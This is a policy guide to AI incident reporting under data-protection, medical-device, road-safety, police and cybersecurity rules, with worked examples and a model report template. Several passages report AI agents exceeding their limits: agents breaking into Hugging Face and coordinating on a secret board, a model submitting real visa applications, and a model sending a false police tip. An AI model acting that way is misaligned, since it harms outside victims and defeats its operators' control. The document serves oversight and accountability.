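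A break-in that exposes personal data may also require a report under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The organisation responsible for the data, called the controller, must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

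The duty to notify a data protection authority usually falls on the victim of a runaway agent. Suppose an agent copies customer records from a French retailer. The retailer has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the French data protection authority, while the agent's developer has five days under the Code to report to the AI Office. European data protection authorities consider a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the retailer had not noticed the copying, the developer's warning could start the 72 hours. The developer should tell the retailer at once whether the agent reached any personal data, even if it cannot yet say whose.

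The 72-hour duty applies to the developer itself if the incident exposes data it is responsible for, such as its users' conversations. The developer may also become responsible for records that its agent has copied onto the developer's servers, though the GDPR was not written with that situation in mind. A report to the AI Office does not replace one to the data protection authority. The GDPR lets a controller provide information in stages, so the developer can send both initial reports while still finding out what the agent took.

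## Reporting deaths and injuries to medical and road-safety regulators

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses a stroke and the patient dies. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for reporting deaths like this, published in 1995, apply to software as well as to physical devices such as pacemakers. California's SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report, since the software is probably not a frontier model.

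When an AI product injures someone, the regulator of that sector is therefore often the first authority to tell. It already has a reporting form, a deadline and staff who understand the product, and it may be able to order a recall. Its rules depend on what the product is for, so they cover small models that the laws on frontier developers do not. Most of these rules apply only after someone suspects the product of causing harm, which is their main weakness.

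### Who must report in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. By December 2025, the agency had cleared more than 1,300 AI devices. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study that found only three devices that had been evaluated for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The agency therefore has to learn much of what it knows about harm to patients from reports made after a device is on sale.

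The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives these duties and deadlines, which run from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury its device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that needs a remedy to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or one of a type the FDA has specified | FDA | 5 working days |
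| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | A death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | A serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Clinician or patient | Anything they choose | FDA | None, because the report is voluntary |

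Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a device has "caused or contributed" to a death if it may have been a factor, including through poor design, misleading labels or user error. So a hospital cannot refuse to report just because a doctor should have caught the software's mistake. To make reporting less frightening, the rules do not necessarily treat a report as an admission of fault, and they bar the FDA from revealing which hospital sent it, except to the manufacturer, to certain officials and in some enforcement cases.

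A manufacturer must act on information from any source, including a complaint or a news story. It must also investigate the cause of each event and obtain any information the hospital left out of its own report, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (text as of June 2026).

Hospitals have no duty to report a malfunction that hurts nobody. If a program stopped sending alerts for a weekend and the staff coped without it, the hospital could restart it without reporting the failure. The manufacturer would have to report the failure if it learned of it and a repeat could kill someone, but it might never find out. Doctors' private offices are exempt even when a patient dies.

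### Europe and the United Kingdom

Manufacturers have less time in the European Union. Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation gives them two days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. They report to the national authority for medical devices. *Serious incident* has a wider meaning here than in the AI Act. It includes a failure that might have led to death or serious harm, so the weekend without alerts could qualify.

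The regulation requires member states to encourage reports from clinicians and patients, but lets each state decide in its own law whether hospitals must report. The EU is also building a central database, but the part that will receive these reports had not opened when *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* appeared in 2026.

Article 73 of the AI Act overlaps only slightly with these rules, because it limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Suppose stroke software missed far more strokes in women than in men, and a woman died as a result. The manufacturer would report the death under the device rules. Once Article 73 applies to medical AI, the manufacturer might also have to report the discrimination, possibly to a different authority. Manufacturers could prepare by checking, whenever they investigate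 a death, whether the software performs worse for some groups of patients.

In Great Britain, manufacturers report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Regulations in force since June 2025 set the same limits of two, 10 and 15 days. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

### A missed stroke, day by day

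Some hospitals use software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist when it finds them. *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care* explains that the FDA classes these programs as triage and notification software, which helps staff decide which cases are most urgent. If the software raises no alert, a radiologist still reads the scan, but perhaps hours later.

This invented case takes place in an American hospital.

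| Date (2026) | What happens | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | The software raises no alert for a patient with a blocked artery in the brain. A radiologist finds the blockage five hours later | None yet |
| Thursday 5 March | The patient dies | The hospital's 10 working days may start |
| Monday 9 March | At a case review, a neurologist points out that the software missed the blockage | The 10 working days have certainly started |
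| Thursday 19 March | | The hospital's report is due if it was aware on 5 March |
| Monday 23 March | The hospital reports to the FDA and the manufacturer | The report is due if the hospital became aware on 9 March. The manufacturer's 30 days start |
| Wednesday 1 April | The manufacturer finds that an update made the software miss blockages on one type of scanner, and that it needs an urgent fix | Its five working days start |
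| Wednesday 8 April | | The manufacturer's urgent report is due |
| Wednesday 22 April | | The manufacturer's ordinary report would have been due |

Federal rules don't require the neurologist to report to the FDA personally. But a hospital becomes aware of an event when its medical staff do, so she should tell the hospital's risk manager the same day. She should also ask the hospital's technical staff to save the scan, the software's log and its version number. If the hospital decides against reporting, she can send the FDA a voluntary report herself.

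The hospital would be wise to use the earlier of its two possible deadlines, because its staff had all the facts by 5 March, even if nobody had put them together. It could also telephone the manufacturer on 9 March, since other hospitals may be using the same faulty update. In the EU or Great Britain, a manufacturer that first heard of the death on 23 March would have to report it by 2 April, almost three weeks before the ordinary American deadline.

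If the neurologist had said nothing, the review might have blamed a busy radiology department, and nobody would have had a duty to report. The software is easy to overlook because its output when it misses a stroke looks the same as when it correctly finds nothing, whereas a nurse can see that a broken infusion pump has stopped.

The hospital might also suspect the software at first and then decide that it did not contribute to the harm. The hospital does not have to report if a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer could reasonably reach that conclusion. That person might reason that the radiologist was responsible for reading the scan, or that the manufacturer had never promised that the software would catch every stroke. Neither is a good reason, because the software may still have contributed to the delay. The hospital has to keep a record of how it decided, but the FDA will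 see the record only if it asks.

Clinicians who recognise a problem with a medical device often don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered harm or other problems linked to a device, but only about 17% had ever reported any. Results varied widely between surveys, so the exact figures are uncertain.

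Whenever a hospital reviews a late or missed diagnosis, it could close part of the gap by also asking whether any software had analysed the patient's data and what the result was.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, but few seem to concern AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 823 AI devices and found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths, neither of which the family blamed on the device.

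Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Their makers may have been more careful about reporting, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people used each product, so these counts don't show which products were most dangerous. The category that includes stroke-alert software had two reports. No such program catches every case, so people probably seldom treat a miss as something to report.

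Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also searched the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 826 had no report or notice in either source. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, including 22 that had no report or notice. A hospital that searched both sources would therefore have found nothing about half of the recalled devices, approximately. The researchers matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some. A manufacturer may also find a fault through its own testing and recall the product before it hurts anyone, so a recall without a report doesn't necessarily mean that reporting failed.

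Other counts are similarly low. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 devices, or roughly 5% of the devices it examined. Only one report concerned a death. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm. It concludes that there is no reliable estimate of how often these devices harm patients.

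The reports that are filed often contain too little information to establish whether the software was at fault. In Babic and colleagues' sample, every report lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Dates and occupations were missing more often than in reports on medical devices in general. Without a location, an investigator cannot tell whether a program is failing at one hospital with unusual patients or everywhere.

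Even a detailed report can be hard to classify. In 2019, the HeartFlow program gave a patient a reassuring result about their heart arteries. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company reported an injury, then traced the false result to a human analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues consider the report misclassified because the software had not failed. But the FDA's definition covers user error as well as malfunctions, so the company seems to have been right to report it. The FDA would learn more if the form had separate fields for whether the patient was hurt, whether the output was wrong, and whether a person or the software made the mistake.

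Many reports also arrive late. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* by Zhou and colleagues, who examined 6,308 summary reports, in which manufacturers group several events together. The reports covered 159,503 events, and 55% of them missed the FDA's 30-day deadline. In 57%, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. The study covered all kinds of devices, mostly high-risk ones, so the figures for AI could be better or worse. But many AI devices are eligible for summary reporting too. Of the 903 that Ren and colleagues studied, 552 qualified for a scheme that lets manufacturers summarise malfunctions.

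The FDA is moving to a new system that should publish reports in real time, according to UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late*. This would help researchers notice a pattern sooner, but it would not fill in details that nobody recorded.

### Why gradual failures do not fit the forms

Manufacturers and hospitals describe each problem to the FDA with standard codes, many of which refer to physical damage. Figures updated in October 2026 on openFDA, the agency's public data service, include codes for breaks, leaks, dead batteries and dental implants that fail to bond with bone. "Computer Software Problem" appears 10,231 times, and the code for problems that have no appropriate code appears 13,293 times. Reporters may well use that second code for hardware too, but none of the common codes describes a program that has slowly become less accurate.

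The forms also cover one event at a time, but an error rate only shows up across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the program.

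The same problem affects the stroke software. Suppose it normally misses 10% of blocked arteries, then starts missing 20%. A hospital that sees 20 such patients a year would expect its misses to rise from two to four. But even at the 10% rate, it would have four or more misses in about 13% of years, so its staff would have no strong reason to suspect a fault. Across 500 similar hospitals, misses would rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, which could hardly be luck. The manufacturer could spot this increase if hospitals sent it every result, including the successes.

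A program can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. This is called drift, and it can happen because the patients change or because the link between their symptoms and the disease changes. For example, a program developed on scans from younger patients may do worse as the average age of a hospital's patients rises. The program is still working as designed, so the hospital has no malfunction to report.

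Software updates cause the opposite difficulty, because the product changes while its name stays the same. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received new software versions. The FDA's rules identify an individual device by details such as its batch, serial number, expiry date and date of manufacture. A manufacturer can record the software version in one of these fields, but if a hospital leaves it out of a report, the report does not identify which version failed. An automatic update may have replaced the faulty version by the time an investigator arrives, so hospitals should record the version whenever they record a suspicious result.

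Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months if they have significantly changed a device's training data or if customers have started using it under different conditions. These reports would alert the FDA to some causes of drift but would not measure it. The EU's device rules come a little closer to measuring drift, because manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. However, someone still has to notice and record those incidents. A better rule for diagnostic software would require manufacturers to compare a sample of its results with the final diagnoses and tell the regulator if accuracy fell below an agreed level. Hospitals would have to do some work to supply the diagnoses.

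### Chatbots that give health advice

A general chatbot may do as much harm as a faulty diagnostic program without being a medical device. Suppose a man describes the signs of a stroke to a chatbot, which tells him to rest, and he dies at home. Whether the chatbot counts as a device depends mainly on its developer's intended use for it, as shown by its labels and marketing. A company that advertises a chatbot for diagnosing illness may have to follow the device rules, but one that sells a general assistant and tells users to see a doctor probably does not.

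If the chatbot isn't a device, neither its developer nor a hospital that later treated such a patient would have a duty to report the death to the FDA. The man's family could submit the FDA's voluntary form, but the form is for devices and other products the FDA regulates, so the agency might do nothing with the report. SB 53 probably wouldn't apply to a single death from bad advice. The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could investigate misleading claims about the chatbot, but the developer would not have to tell them about the death.

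In Europe, if the chatbot runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the developer would probably have to report the user's death to the AI Office within 10 days under the Code of Practice. European officials might therefore learn of a death that nobody had to report to an American agency. But the developer may not find out that the user has died unless the family complains.

For now, an American family should save the conversation and send it to the developer and the state attorney general. If the patient was using a health app built on the chatbot, the family should also tell the FDA and the company that runs the app, because the app may be a medical device even if the chatbot is not.

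The FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October 2026, according to TechTarget. The paper considers how to monitor these devices once they are on sale. Device rules will not help much with chatbots that fall outside the definition of a medical device, and it would be impractical to require advance approval for every general chatbot just because some users ask about their symptoms. But a duty to report deaths does not depend on approval. Congress could require developers to tell the FDA when they have good reason to think that a chatbot's health advice contributed to a death, without changing the rest of device law.

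### Crashes of automated vehicles

The American road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relies less on companies' suspicions about what caused a crash. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes whether or not they think the automation was to blame. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and partial automation, which steers and controls speed while a human must stay alert.

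A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, and if any of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car
- an airbag inflated
- a truck towed a vehicle away (automated driving systems only)

The report is due within five calendar days after the company receives notice of the crash. Makers and operators of automated driving systems must also report some less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month. These include any crash with more than $1,000 of expected damage, and crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

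A company can receive notice from a news story, a customer or a lawsuit, and it has to report even if it has not verified the facts. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA explains that it wants reports while the evidence is fresh and that checking each claim first would delay them. The company can send corrections later. After the Medicare break-in, by contrast, OpenAI checked its facts before telling Services Australia.

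A rule based on visible events is also easier to enforce. NHTSA checks companies' reports against police reports, news coverage and drivers' complaints to find crashes the companies left out. It can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company can still file a misleading report, as the robotaxi operator Cruise did in 2023 when it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Consumer Reports, a testing and advocacy group, complained in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the 2025 version of the rule dropped some earlier requirements and did little about underreporting.

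The order does not cover dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. If a driverless car ran a red light without causing a crash, its operator would not have to report it. NHTSA has declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It expects roughly 110 companies to file about 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking an average of two hours. The order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

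Medical regulators could apply the same idea to some diagnostic software. A hospital might have to report every patient diagnosed with a stroke after the software had checked their scan and raised no alert. Nobody would need to decide first whether the software was at fault. At the error rate in the earlier example, a hospital that used the software on 20 stroke patients a year would send about two reports, which would take four hours in total if they were as simple as NHTSA's. Most would describe misses that the manufacturer had expected. But if hospitals also reported how many stroke patients' scans the software had checked, the FDA could calculate how often it missed a stroke and see whether that rate was rising.

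## When to tell the police or a security agency

A company needs the police or a security agency when an incident calls for arresting a thief, tracing a stolen file or helping a hospital get an intruder off its network. A medical or road-safety regulator can order a recall, but it cannot do any of these things.

Police investigate crimes and respond to threats to life. Cyber-defence agencies help organisations contain attacks, and they also warn other likely targets. Intelligence agencies collect secrets, mostly about foreign states, and seldom regulate companies. After a serious cyberattack in the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victim, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursues the attacker, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence. A draft response plan from CISA (2025) treats these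 as separate lines of work.

Some other countries combine cyber defence and foreign intelligence in one agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications, and the Australian Signals Directorate both spies abroad and defends networks at home. A company that asks either of them for help is also telling an intelligence agency about the incident.

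### Where to report in each country

| | Police | Cyber defence | Suspected foreign state | AI testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 911 if life is in danger; otherwise an FBI field office or the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center | CISA's Incident Reporting Portal | An FBI field office | CAISSI, part of the standards agency NIST |
| United Kingdom | 999 if life is in danger; otherwise Report Fraud, which also takes cybercrime reports (101 in Scotland) | The NCSC's online incident form | The NCSC or MI5, the domestic security service | AI Security Institute |
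| Australia | 000 if life is in danger; otherwise the ReportCyber website | The Signals Directorate's hotline, 1300 CYBER1 | The National Security Hotline, 1800 123 400 | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| European Union | 112 if life is in danger; otherwise the national police | The national computer security incident response team | The national security service | The AI Office, which is also the regulator |

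Emergency numbers connect callers to local services, so someone in San Francisco who dials 911 about a user in Ohio will reach dispatchers in San Francisco. The caller should look up the number for the police where the user is, or call the FBI's tip line, which is open day and night. Europol, the EU's police agency, supports national forces and does not take crime reports from the public.

The testing institutes examine advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Their staff will probably understand a strange test result much faster than a police officer would. But outside the EU, the institutes are not regulators and cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

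### The new American channels

The American institute's full name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026).

On 16 October, CAISSI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent compromises the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. An incident can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies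 do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

The takeover of OpenAI's internal service would almost certainly count. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should first make any reports the law requires, including those to CISA and the police. It should then tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, which also want to hear about near misses. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why.

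The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, may become another channel for reporting incidents. Trump created it on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its first case came within days. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model could not load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

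No law backs that demand. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new rules at its first meeting, on 15 October, but adopted a charter giving it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system through which AI companies can warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). For now, telling the task force may be politically wise, but it doesn't fulfil any legal duty.

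### Whom to call first

A company can go through these questions in order and act on every one that applies.

1. **Could someone soon die or be badly hurt?** Call the police where that person is. Give them the name and location if you have them, the exact words or events that worry you, and a number that someone will answer all night. If an agent is interfering with equipment, such as a hospital's, call whoever runs the equipment too.
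2. **Is an attack still going on?** If your own agent is responsible, stop it and warn the victim. Then call the cyber-defence agency, which can look for the same activity elsewhere. If the attacker is a person, call the police as well.
3. **Has someone copied model weights?** Call the FBI or the national police the same day. The thief may have stored the copy on a rented server, and police can require the server's owner to preserve its records before they disappear.
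4. **Could a foreign state be involved?** One sign is an intruder who ignores customers' payment details and goes for research or weights. Another is an employee with hidden ties to a foreign government. Report a suspicion without waiting for proof, because the evidence that would settle it may be classified.
5. **Has testing revealed a capability that could help someone build a weapon?** Tell the testing institute that you have a sensitive finding and ask for a secure channel before you send any details. If a user seems to be building a weapon, treat it as a threat to life. Each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.

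None of these agencies can do the whole job, and telling one of them seldom satisfies a regulator.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it cannot do | Reporting duty it may satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Visit a suspect, obtain a warrant, seize servers, make arrests | Repair a network, or recall a model that has spread | California's 24-hour duty to tell an authority about imminent danger |
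| Cyber-defence agency | Analyse an attack, advise on containing it, warn other targets | Arrest anyone, or normally enter a private network without consent | Cybersecurity laws that name it as the recipient |
| Intelligence agency | Compare the evidence with what it secretly knows about foreign states | Prosecute, or usually explain its conclusions in public | Usually none |
| AI testing institute | Reproduce the model's behaviour and judge how dangerous it is | Investigate a crime or order a recall | Usually none, except that the EU's AI Office receives reports under the AI Act |

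The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, for example, gives many large organisations 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident. But a developer that told only a national response team might still have to report to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though the guidance isn't binding.

Telling the police can sometimes let a company delay notifying others. Most American data breach laws let a company delay telling its customers if police say the notice would harm an investigation. The US attorney general can also allow a public company to delay telling investors when disclosure would threaten national security or public safety. The company should get any request for delay in writing, with an end date, and should not assume it covers other reports.

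An AI incident may also harm the police themselves. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, Hoefer reports, though most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed. Still, the right response on discovering a false tip is to telephone the police within the hour, because detectives may be acting on it.

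### The critical-infrastructure reporting rule

In 2022, the US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which creates a much broader duty to report cyberattacks. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its legal deadline in October 2025 and then a target in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* reports that CISA also missed a September target, then sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 for a review that was still under way on 11 November. The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

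An organisation covered by the rule will have 72 hours to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident, starting when it reasonably believes that one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 2024 draft covers all the larger companies and some smaller ones in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and information technology. One security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that this comes to about 316,000 organisations. CISA will be able to subpoena organisations that don't report.

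The organisation that suffers the incident has the duty to report it. If a developer's agent broke into an electricity company, the electricity company would have to report the incident, but the developer might not have to. A warning from the developer could start the company's 72-hour reporting period, much as it can under European privacy law.

But large AI developers probably belong to the information technology sector, so they may have to report attacks on their own systems. This could fill one of the worst gaps in California's law, which does not require developers to report stolen weights until someone is hurt. Under the draft rule, the theft of a leading model's weights would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, which developers would have to report within 72 hours. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report a takeover by its own AI agents, because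 the rule depends on someone acting "without lawful authority" and was not written with such agents in mind.

CISA may accept a report a company has already made to another federal agency, if the two agencies have an agreement to share information. Other reporting duties will continue, such as the existing requirement that defence contractors with security clearances report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours (Mondaq, *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*). Until CISA's rule takes effect, most private companies can use its portal voluntarily.

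### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*. Some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but decided the case did not meet its threshold for referring it to the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) notes that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

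OpenAI has described its threshold for telling the police in two ways. A company statement in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The second test is harder to meet because someone can be dangerous without typing a plan into a chatbot.

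OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Staff can now refer a case even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, because OpenAI discovered after the attack that the killer had a second account.

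According to the letter, the work on the new criteria took place "several months" earlier, so OpenAI had probably loosened them before the attack. The letter does not mention any review of accounts that staff had already banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have led OpenAI to refer the case to the police before the attack, though nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the killings. A company that lowers its threshold should review the recent cases it decided not to refer, starting with those its staff disagreed about.

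OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Other lawsuits allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled advice to call the police. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Whatever the courts find, people responsible for a company's reputation should have no vote on whether to call the police.

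### The privacy case against broad referral

OpenAI told CityNews that it avoids referring too many people because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. Even a low error rate could produce many mistaken referrals. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, and reviewers catch all ten but also wrongly refer one in every 100,000 of the others. The police would get ten correct referrals and about 5,000 mistaken ones. Many of the 5,000 might be novelists, angry teenagers or people frightened by their own thoughts, and a visit from armed officers can go badly for someone in a mental-health crisis. Other users might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

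This is a strong argument against automatic referral, but a weaker one against referring the Tumbler Ridge account. An automated filter had flagged that account, human reviewers had examined it, and the company had considered it dangerous enough to ban. Employees had also asked the company to call the police. Few accounts can meet all of these conditions.

CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, objects to letting companies choose their own reporting thresholds. It notes that the law requires banks to report transactions linked to money laundering. The comparison is useful, but it also shows the danger of a broad duty. American banks file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year. Those reports rarely send police to someone's home, but reports about AI users could do so more often.

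In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets companies that carry or store people's messages disclose those messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. The act does not require them to do so, and it is unsettled whether it covers chatbots.

A narrow duty to report seems better than leaving the decision to the company or adopting a rule like the one for banks. When human reviewers ban an account for violence and cannot rule out a real threat, a specialist from outside the company could decide within a day whether to refer the case to the police. The company would send them only the messages that caused concern, and would publish the number of referrals each year. Police forces could publish how many referrals had been useful, which would provide better evidence for setting the threshold.

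### The intrusion that OpenAI did not report in 2023

OpenAI also did not report an earlier incident to the police. In early 2023, a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, though not from the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

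OpenAI may have been right about the hacker. But the FBI could have compared the intrusion with others that the company knew nothing about, and reporting it would have been a small burden.

### Why companies prefer security agencies, and what it costs

Reporting to a security agency can be more attractive than reporting to a regulator. Large agencies answer calls at night, while a regulator may have only a web form. Their staff know how intruders work and can receive details that would be dangerous to send in an ordinary email. For example, before saying much in public, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that their models had found.

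Security agencies also keep information secret, which appeals to companies that fear a claimant's lawyer will use a candid report against them. CIRCIA partly addresses this fear by exempting companies' reports from freedom-of-information requests and largely barring regulators from punishing a company based on its report alone.

The same secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to check the company or the agency. If OpenAI had told only the NSA about the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research might never have examined the agents' behaviour. GovAI says that voluntary investigations of this kind have produced concrete safety lessons, though their limited scope left important questions open. A security agency may also want to use the models it hears about, or to exploit a flaw a model has found, so it isn't a neutral judge of what the public should know.

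The new American channels make this more pressing, because a Pentagon official is designing one and the NSA helps to run another. A company can still get the agency's speed and expertise while keeping some scrutiny. It can send its report to the regulator the same day it calls the agency, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. If the agency asks it to keep quiet, the company can record who asked, why and until when, and give that record to its board.

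## Writing the report and having it checked by outsiders

Three days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, neither company had disclosed exactly when the break-in happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) notes that Hugging Face, in a post on Thursday 16 July, had dated the attack only to "earlier this week". It had begun the previous Saturday, so anyone who used the post to decide which of their own logs to search could have missed the first two days.

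### What a useful report contains

A regulator needs a fuller report than a victim does. The victim mainly needs to know how to fix the security flaw, while the regulator also has to judge how serious the incident was, why it happened and whether it could happen elsewhere. The examples below use what is now known about the Hugging Face break-in.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What the system did, in order, and how many copies of it took part | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |
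| Dates | When the incident began and ended, when staff first noticed something, and when they understood it | The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| System | The model and version, whether customers can use it, and what it had access to | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards | Which were on, which were off and which failed | OpenAI had switched off its filters against dangerous hacking, and the barrier around the test failed |
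| Harm | Confirmed harm first, then possible harm | Agents downloaded four private code repositories |
| Cause | The likely cause and the evidence for it | Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed |
| Unknowns | What staff have not checked, and what they checked without finding an answer | In July, how many agents had taken part |
| Response | Steps so far and the date of the next update | OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date |

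The cause is the easiest field to get wrong. OpenAI attributed the agents' misbehavior to impossible tasks combined with a lot of time to work on them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives one of the figures behind this explanation: 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their secret message board came from the hardest 22%. That fits the explanation, but agents may also discuss hard tasks more because they spend longer on them. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence, since some of them cited the task's impossibility as a reason to continue the attack.

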